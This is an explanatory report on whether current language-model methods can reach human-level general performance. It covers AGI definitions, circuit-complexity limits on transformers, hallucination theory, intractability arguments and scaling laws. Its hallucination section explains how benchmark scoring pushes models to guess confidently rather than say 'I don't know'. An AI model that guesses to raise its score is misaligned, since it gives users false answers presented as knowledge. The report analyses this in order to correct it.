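# Can today's AI methods reach human-level general performance, and how much of AI's economic effect depends on it?

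## What the question is and which systems it is about

Most leading artificial intelligence systems are large language models (LLMs), large neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and are then trained further for practical use. Most LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation. These systems now write software, solve mathematical problems and hold conversations, and researchers disagree on how far the same methods can go. Some expect them to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all tasks. Others think that something in the design or training prevents this, and that AGI will need new inventions.

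The answer matters economically because machines that could do nearly all tasks would remove the limit that the supply of human labour sets on output, while machines that could do only some would leave output limited by the tasks people still have to do. This is partly why forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ, and why people disagree about whether the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that technology companies are spending on AI infrastructure is justified.

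### How a transformer produces text

Before text enters the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The network also needs each token's position, because attention alone doesn't account for word order.

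The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two steps. In the attention step, every position draws on itself and the positions before it. For position i the layer computes a query vector qᵢ, and for each position j up to and including i it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. It compares the query with every key and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

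aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and the sum runs over all positions m up to i. Position i then receives a weighted average of the value vectors, with weights aᵢⱼ. In the sentence "The cup fell off the shelf and it broke", the position of "it" might give a large weight to "cup", so that the vector for "it" carries information about the cup. A layer makes several such comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned queries and keys. In the layer's other step, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

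Developers fix the number of layers before training begins, so every token gets the same number of processing steps, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a hard calculation. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A program picks one of the likely tokens and appends it to the text, and the network runs again to produce the next one. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs of the network.

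The network first gets its weights, the numbers that govern all this, from pretraining. It goes through a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. Because no position can draw on later ones, the network can make its predictions for all positions in a text at the same time. Recurrent networks, the previous standard, had to process a text token by token, and the difference did much to make very large training runs practical. However, attention compares every position with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs roughly four times as many comparisons.

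### What developers have added since

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe what came next in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 showed how much such models improve when they are made larger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further, then made conversational systems such as ChatGPT possible. Reasoning models followed and did better than earlier models on many tasks in coding, mathematics and science.

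Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of the kinds of token sequences that led to success. Unlike pretraining, this process rewards attempts that work, whether or not they resemble anything a person has written. A reasoning model still emits one token at a time, but the common description of LLMs as next-word predictors covers only part of how developers now train them.

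These models also write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which loosens the limit set by a fixed number of layers. A 100-layer network that answers immediately uses 100 layers of processing to produce its first answer token. If it first writes 2,000 tokens of working, it goes through about 200,000 layer steps before the answer. Each written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, where the next pass can use it. The model can therefore use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one.

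The model runs within ordinary software called a scaffold. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to search for something or run a program, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A scaffold can also save notes to files, have the model retry a failed attempt, or divide a job among several copies of the model.

### Four meanings of "architecture"

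Much of the argument over these systems is about whether their "architecture" is adequate, but people use that word for different things. Some mean the network, with its attention and fixed number of layers. A proof that a transformer cannot carry out some computation in a single pass is about architecture in this sense.

Others mean the training objective. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate and a prominent critic of LLMs, has proposed a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes it as a way to learn abstract representations of the world by observation instead of by token prediction. Despite the name, it mainly changes what the network learns to predict, and an engineer could build one out of transformers.

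Another complaint is that a model gains no lasting skill from its work, because its weights normally stay fixed after release. This is due to how companies train and deploy models, not to the transformer architecture, which would be the same if the weights kept changing. Finally, people who use AI products are usually thinking of the whole system, including its tools, stored notes and checks.

Some claims are true of a network alone but false of the system that includes it. For example, a language model alone can't reliably name the winner of an election held after its training ended, because its weights contain no record of the result. With a search tool, the same model can answer correctly. It writes a query, the scaffold adds a news page to its input, and attention carries the winner's name from the page into the answer. The search doesn't change the weights, so the next user's question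 will need another search unless the scaffold has saved a note. Whether such notes can substitute for learning is a harder question, and an election result is about the easiest case because it fits on one line.

Writers on the limits of LLMs do not always say which systems they are judging. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) argues that no single architectural advance can produce AGI, and calls transformer-based LLMs the dominant paradigm through early 2026. He describes them as systems trained to predict subsequent tokens from prior context. That is a fair description of pretraining, but it omits the later reinforcement learning and the tools. Forecasters disagree about the combination of transformer-based models with pretraining, reinforcement learning, chain of thought and scaffolds, all improved incrementally. This report calls that combination "current methods".

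### What counts as human-level

"Human-level general performance" also needs a careful definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues for the research group AI Impacts, asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to disregard tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

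OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its chief executive restated the company's mission in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), without defining the term again. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was drafted by LLMs with human direction and checking, use a similar but less demanding definition: systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of domains.

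| | Grace and colleagues | OpenAI | Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every task | Most economically valuable work | Most economically valuable work, in many domains |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than humans | Equal to humans or better |
| Cost | Lower than that of human workers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Autonomy | Machines work unaided | "Highly autonomous" | Less central than task performance |
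| Physical work | Included, with no exemption | Not stated | Not stated |

Physical work makes the largest practical difference. The survey's milestones include folding laundry and installing the wiring in a house, and "every task" plainly covers both. A system that runs on a server, however capable, would fall short of high-level machine intelligence until someone built robots that did such jobs better and more cheaply than people. A forecaster might therefore give a late date because of the limits of motors and batteries, while thinking that current methods are sufficient for desk work.

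The other two definitions leave room for a system without a body. How much room depends on whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, which OpenAI does not specify. Sarma and colleagues discuss robotics mainly as an obstacle to putting AI to use in the economy, which suggests that they mean mainly cognitive work. They also list a stricter definition that is explicitly limited to cognitive tasks. An AI that meets it matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all of these tasks, and so could automate almost all remote cognitive work.

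Small changes of wording can move the answers a long way, so a date for "human-level AI" means little without the definition respondents were given. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer round of the survey. In that round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the date by which respondents gave even odds that machines could automate all occupations was 56 years later than the equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues found a gap of about 70 years in 2023, which they called surprising and could not explain, though they point out that the two questions had different preambles. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of four particular jobs, including truck driver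 and surgeon, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

### Two questions and three positions

Sarma and colleagues divide the technical dispute into two questions. The first is whether scaling, meaning more computing power and data, will keep making AI more capable. The second is whether those capabilities would be enough for general intelligence.

The two questions can have different answers. Prediction error could keep falling for years without systems ever gaining some necessary ability, such as reliable reasoning about cause and effect. Or the gains could stop, but only after systems had become good enough for most paid work. Measurements of how performance changes with size help show whether gains will continue, but they are weak evidence about whether any particular ability is out of reach.

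On continuation, optimists point out that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power, have held over several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has given a principled reason for them to break at a given point. Doubters reply that high-quality human text is finite, and it is unsettled whether model-generated data can fully replace it. On sufficiency, optimists cite the breadth of what a single model can now do, from medicine to programming. Doubters cite failures on problems unlike those in training, and argue that the models lack world models, which are internal models that predict how actions will change a situation. Some doubters also argue that current systems could not invent the methods that would replace them, so people would have to make the breakthroughs.

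Both sides expect benchmark scores to rise, so higher scores won't show which side is right. Sarma and colleagues would instead check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more do better on new kinds of tasks. They concede that nobody yet has a good way to tell real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between known examples.

The dispute is also hard to settle because both sides could claim the same success unless they say beforehand what would count as a new paradigm. The claim that scaling suffices, as Sarma and colleagues state it, already includes tools, chain of thought and incremental improvements to the architecture, so a supporter can count reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as one more increment. A critic can count the same technique as a new invention, required because larger-scale pretraining was not enough. Similarly, some critics call for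 combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, but a model that writes and runs a program already does something like this.

Sarma and colleagues group the possible answers into three broad positions, presented as ideal types. "Scaling maximalists" expect current architectures to reach AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, with more computing power and AI's own help in research. "Paradigm shift advocates" think that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, needs further inventions. They range from people who expect targeted changes to the architecture to be enough, with AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s, to people who expect a more radical departure, with AGI in the 2050s or later.

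"Economic skeptics" may accept early dates for the technology, but they expect regulation, liability, the reorganisation of firms and the slow building of physical equipment to delay its effects until the 2040s or beyond. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when businesses and consumers can use it widely, and when it shows up in productivity or employment. When American factories electrified, gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. The delay could be much shorter for AI, because software spreads faster than wiring and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own installation. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment before 2045 could both be right.

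## What theory proves about transformers

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can perform in a single pass, because a result computed at one position is available to other positions only in the next layer. A longer input adds positions and therefore computation, but the extra computation runs in parallel, so the chain of dependent steps does not get longer.

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit here is an idealised network of simple gates that operate on bits and are connected without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one per length.

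TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that a family of circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each gate may take any number of inputs and can test whether at least k of them are on. This lets a TC⁰ circuit take a majority vote or add up a long column of numbers in a fixed number of stages. In the "uniform" version of the class, one small program must generate the circuits for all lengths, which prevents anyone from building in answers separately for each length.

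Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that log-precision transformers can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰. "Log-precision" means that the number of bits in each of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough to record a position in the text, but not to store the whole text in one number. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how such proofs usually work. They construct a small circuit for each operation in a layer, using threshold gates for the averages that attention takes, and then connect the circuits of successive layers. Because the number of layers is constant, the combined circuit also has constant depth.

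Some earlier papers showed that transformers can compute anything a computer can, but they assumed numbers of unlimited precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) showed that the limit still holds at levels of precision far beyond what is practical to compute with.

### Five objects and a long list of swaps

Suppose five objects stand in a row, in the order A B C D E, and the task is to give their order after a list of swaps. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2 gives B A C D E, and then swapping those in places 2 and 3 gives B C A D E. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B D E, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough. With only two objects, counting would be enough, because an even number of swaps leaves them where they started, and a threshold circuit can tell odd from even at constant depth. For five objects, nobody has found a method that works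 at constant depth for lists of every length.

A circuit can partly shorten the work by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement, and then combining those rearrangements in pairs again. This reduces a list of 1,000 swaps to one rearrangement in 10 rounds, and a list of a million in 20. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows this way, with the logarithm of the input's length. The five-object problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so a constant-depth threshold method for it would yield one for every other problem in the class, and TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same.

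The claim that a transformer cannot solve the problem in a single pass therefore rests on the assumption that TC⁰ differs from NC¹. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that theorists widely conjecture that the five-object problem lies outside TC⁰, but there is no proof. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that theorists have not even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P, the apparently far larger class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It would be very surprising if the classes were equal, and most researchers in the field assume they are not.

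Even if the assumption holds, the result applies to a fixed network and lists of unlimited length. If each round of combining took two layers, a 100-layer network could do 50 rounds, enough to handle a list of about a million billion swaps, which is too long to fit in any model's input. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their result is asymptotic and does not rule out practical transformers solving hard problems when inputs are small. The result also concerns exact solutions and does not cover models that read their own earlier output.

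Assuming TC⁰ differs from P, they list other problems that a single pass cannot solve exactly at every size, including solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a given grammar can generate a given sentence. More speculatively, they suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which would affect some proposed replacements too. The parallelism that made very large training runs practical may therefore also restrict what a single pass can compute. They say the restriction could also help by narrowing the range of functions that training has to search, but they have no evidence that it does.

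### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) considers a transformer that writes intermediate tokens before it answers. It shows that the gain in expressive power depends on how the number of these tokens grows with input length, n.

| Written steps | Rough number when n = 1,000 | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|---|
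| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic in n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Linear in n | 1,000 | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, including the five-object swaps |
| Polynomial in n | 1,000,000, if the number grows as n² | With no fixed limit on the power of n, exactly the problems in P |

A finite automaton is a machine that has a fixed number of states and updates its state after each symbol it reads. Five objects can be arranged in 120 orders, so an automaton with 120 states, one for each, can track their order as they are swapped.

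The swap problem becomes easy when the model can write out intermediate steps. The model reads "swap places 1 and 2" and writes B A C D E. On the next pass, attention picks out that order and the second instruction, and the network writes B C A D E. Each update is a lookup among 1,200 cases (120 orders times 10 possible swaps), however long the list of swaps is. After 1,000 swaps the model has written 1,000 orders, and the last one is the answer. If it wrote only ten orders, it would have to process 100 swaps at each step, and that number would keep growing with longer lists. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. They showed only that such short chains stay within a class somewhat larger than TC⁰, while Kolaitis and Sengupta prove a tighter bound of TC⁰ itself.

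The result for polynomial numbers of steps comes from making the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes a token for each step of the machine, and this chain of thought serves as the machine's memory. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the head's current position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and reads the symbol written then.

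This construction needs somewhat idealised parts, such as attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, and a small change to how the network normalises its vectors. It also assumes that every step is correct, but a real model can make a mistake at any step. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice. A million passes for an input of 1,000 tokens, for example, would be a lot of computation for one answer.

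A model can get more serial steps without writing text if developers run the same layers repeatedly on its internal vectors before it produces a token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work had shown that such looped transformers can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do, with the same number of iterations. Critics who say that a transformer cannot reason serially are right about a single pass, on the usual assumptions, but they would need a different argument against a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

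### Why language models state falsehoods

Circuit theory deals with questions whose answers follow from the input, but language models also get facts wrong because they never learned them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

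Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain them by way of a simpler task, which is to judge whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements are true ones drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors drawn evenly from all the plausible ones. A language model can act as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. For a model fresh from pretraining, they prove that

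error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, the misjudgement rate is the share of test statements that the model judges wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training distribution.

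Both kinds of mistake the judge can make affect what the model writes. If the judge accepts a falsehood, the model produces that falsehood with probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects true statements, the model gives them too little probability. A calibrated model must then put the missing probability on other statements below the threshold, and where false statements far outnumber true ones, most of it goes to falsehoods.

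If a model always names a date when asked for a birthday that appears nowhere in its training text, there is one valid answer and there are 364 errors. A calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, which is correct for all the errors and wrong for the true date, so its misjudgement rate is one half. The miscalibration term is zero, so by the inequality the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.726%.

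The theory gives a rough forecast of how often models hallucinate about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. Kalai and Vempala derived an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 paper extends it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

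Any system that closely fits the distribution of its training text faces the same pressure, whether or not it is a transformer or predicts one token at a time. A poor design can add further errors. Older models that looked only at the previous two words couldn't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "She lost it and was completely out of", because "She" was too far back. A transformer can attend to "She", but a better architecture won't supply a birthday that the data never contained.

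The inequality strongly constrains only calibrated models, and calibration is a by-product of the pretraining objective. A model can avoid errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system with a database of questions and a calculator. It answers what it can look up or work out and otherwise says "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining.

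"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations persist after further training largely because of how developers grade models. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points. If a model is 80% confident in its answer, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. If it is 95% confident, its expected score is half a point, so it should answer.

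The mathematics here establishes only the best strategy for a given exam. It would take experiments to find out how much current models hallucinate because of exams, since that depends on how companies train them.

Other theorists make a stronger claim, that every computable model must hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents several such proofs. The clearest uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this in every case. If a language model got only finitely many cases wrong, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by looking up the correct answers to those cases in a table and using the model for the rest. The model must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases.

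That proof is sound, but it requires the model to answer yes or no every time. A model can avoid the result by saying "I don't know" when it cannot tell, just as the system with the database and the calculator does. The proof also doesn't show how often hard cases come up in use, whereas Kalai and colleagues connect the error rate to something researchers can count in the training data.

### The claim that human-level cognition is too hard to learn

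Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) address AGI directly in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore reproduce it in principle. But they claim that learning it from data is intractable, because the resources required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations involved that no one could ever supply them. They infer that any system built in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, however impressive it looks.

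They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine learning method, present or future, and can draw as many perfect examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviour. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of things people might do in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of choosing at random. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n, the length of the situation's description, grows, but no faster than one over a fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's program therefore has to beat random choice by only a small margin, and her method may fail most of the time.

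The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. Someone supplies samples of inputs paired with one-bit answers and promises that either a short, fast program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold. Her method would therefore solve this problem, which is NP-hard. An efficient solution to an NP-hard problem would give efficient solutions to many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

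Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of D changes between the informal account and the proof. Informally, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, including one whose answers come from a cryptographic function designed to look random. A method that learned human behaviour would not have to work on those samples, so it would not solve the hard problem. If the method did have to work on every such distribution, the theorem would only confirm that some functions are too hard to learn, which Guerzhoy notes has long been known.

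He tests the argument by applying it to other tasks. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same steps would "prove" that no system can efficiently learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though neural networks learned to do that well in 2012. The steps would also "prove" that no system can learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial. It would be a similar mistake to call a particular logic puzzle hard because its general class is NP-complete, since some puzzles in that class have a structure that makes them easy.

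Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, because actual engineers have worse data than their idealised conditions assume. But they also require the learner to cope with arbitrary distributions, which makes the problem harder, and they do not show that the idealised conditions offset this. Human behaviour is highly structured. Recorded chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. Natural images also have regularities, which convolutional networks, an older design for vision, are built to exploit.

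A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and would have to show that no learning method has built-in tendencies suited to it. Guerzhoy questions one possible approach, which is to argue that part of human behaviour is hard to learn because people can carry out arbitrary algorithms. He doubts that they can do so in their heads, because they have limited working memory and usually turn to pen and paper. If the written working is part of the data, learning becomes easier. His objection defeats the proof as it stands, but he does not claim to have proved that AGI is achievable by learning, so the question remains open.

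The remaining proofs by Mohsin and colleagues have much the same weakness as the one Guerzhoy criticises. To show that every model in a list must fail somewhere, they number the models and the possible inputs, then define the "true" answer to input 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, the true answer to input 2 as something other than what model 2 outputs, and so on, so that each model is wrong at least once. But the facts of chemistry or tax law don't depend on what a model outputs, so the proofs don't apply to a model's answers on those subjects.

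They also claim that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, but their proof does not show this. It assigns input k to the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof still establishes only one failure per model. Assigning infinitely many inputs to each model would repair the proof, but the correct answers would still be defined to contradict the models. They also argue, correctly, that there are more possible functions than a system with a description of fixed length can represent. This limit would matter in practice if the answers to people's questions were as patternless as a randomly chosen function, which is true of birthdays but not of grammar or arithmetic.

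### Human limits, and what training finds

AGI is usually defined by comparison with people, and people would fail many of these tests too. Someone who listened to 1,000 swaps with nothing to write on would lose track of the objects long before the end. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, the halting proof also applies to people. To rule out human-level performance, a theorist would have to find a task that people can do but the whole system, including its written steps and tools, cannot.

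Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue on other grounds that AGI is mathematically impossible. They say that people, and the processes that produce intelligence, are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can generate will capture. They also point to open-ended environments that are "non-ergodic", which roughly means that long-run averages from the past are a poor guide to how one particular future will go. But people act in the same environments without an exact model of them, or of themselves. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a reason why a machine would have to model the world better than people do to perform as well.

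Theorems about what a network can express also leave out how it gets its weights. The negative results hold even for the best possible weights, so if no setting of the weights solves a problem, no amount of training will. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. Some transformer can solve every problem in P, given enough written steps, but pretraining and reinforcement learning may not find the weights that do it. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating these formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

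The gap shows up even in very easy problems. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Threshold gates are well suited to counting, so circuit theory doesn't rule out a correct answer in a single pass. But the model receives the word as four tokens, so to count the Ds it needs to have learned which letters each token contains. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter in its chain of thought and correctly answered 1.

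## What happens as models are made larger

Circuit theory can show what some setting of a transformer's weights would compute, but researchers have to train models to find out what more size and data bring. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, the smallest with 70 million weights and the largest with over 16 billion, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

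L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, the average penalty per token in pretraining. N is the number of weights, usually called parameters, and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

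Training compute, the computing power a training run uses, is roughly proportional to N times D because every token passes through all the parameters. A developer with ten times the compute can therefore multiply both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.16. With the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues published, 0.34 and 0.28, the size term falls to about 68% of its original value and the data term to about 72%. Another tenfold increase would bring them to about 46% and 52%. Each tenfold increase removes a similar fraction of what is left, so the absolute gains get smaller, and E does not change.

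Hoffmann and colleagues advised developers to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Developers had been making models larger while using about the same amount of text. To test the advice, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much data as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. The two used the same compute, but Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the best ratio for a fixed training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, while Gopher and GPT-3 had only one or two. Some developers now go far above 20 because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a larger one.

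### How well the formula is known

The formula's published values were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and refitted the formula.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
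| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, so it stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed this. The original paper also rounded β down to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify the paper's narrow margin of error for one exponent.

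The refitted formula still supports scaling model size and training data equally. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter. The original values implied about 70, which conflicted with how the team had trained Chinchilla. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes an independent check that also supports equal scaling and a much wider margin of error.

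With the refitted exponents, ten times as much compute cuts the two terms to about 67% and 66% of their previous values. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss to about 1.92, so the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%.

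Forecasts for much larger models are less certain than a single fitted curve suggests. For each of four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for other curves that fit the data at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Part of the spread arose because the standard procedure failed to find the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

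### From prediction error to skill

A fall in loss from 1.97 to 1.92 could accompany a large gain in ability or almost none, because the loss is an average over all tokens. In a worked solution to an algebra problem, most tokens are routine wording and a few contain the steps that determine the answer. A model could learn to get those few right with little effect on its average loss. It could also lower its average loss just by learning more surnames and football scores. The formula therefore doesn't set a limit on ability or guarantee that any particular ability will appear.

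Loss is still a useful guide to capability when the training data stay the same. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with equal loss got about the same scores, whether they had reached it with more parameters or more text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes later work that found the same result across different architectures, as long as the pretraining data were fixed. If this holds generally, a new architecture that reaches the same loss on the same text might change the cost of training but would not make the model more capable.

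A model's score on a particular task is harder to predict than its loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied noisily or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better.

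Some of the disorder in test results comes from how researchers run the tests. One reading-comprehension task showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were too similar, but it did show a trend in a group with a wider range of losses. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute under controlled conditions. Scaling laws for loss are better evidence that models will improve in general than that they will acquire a specific skill a job requires.

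### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. If emergence is common, a current model's failure at a task is weak evidence that the next generation will fail too, but nobody can count on a missing ability to appear.

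Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it succeeds 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77%. Accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a hundred questions.

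They checked this on GPT-3 and related models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but added many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on a large benchmark appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave either full or no credit on multiple-choice questions.

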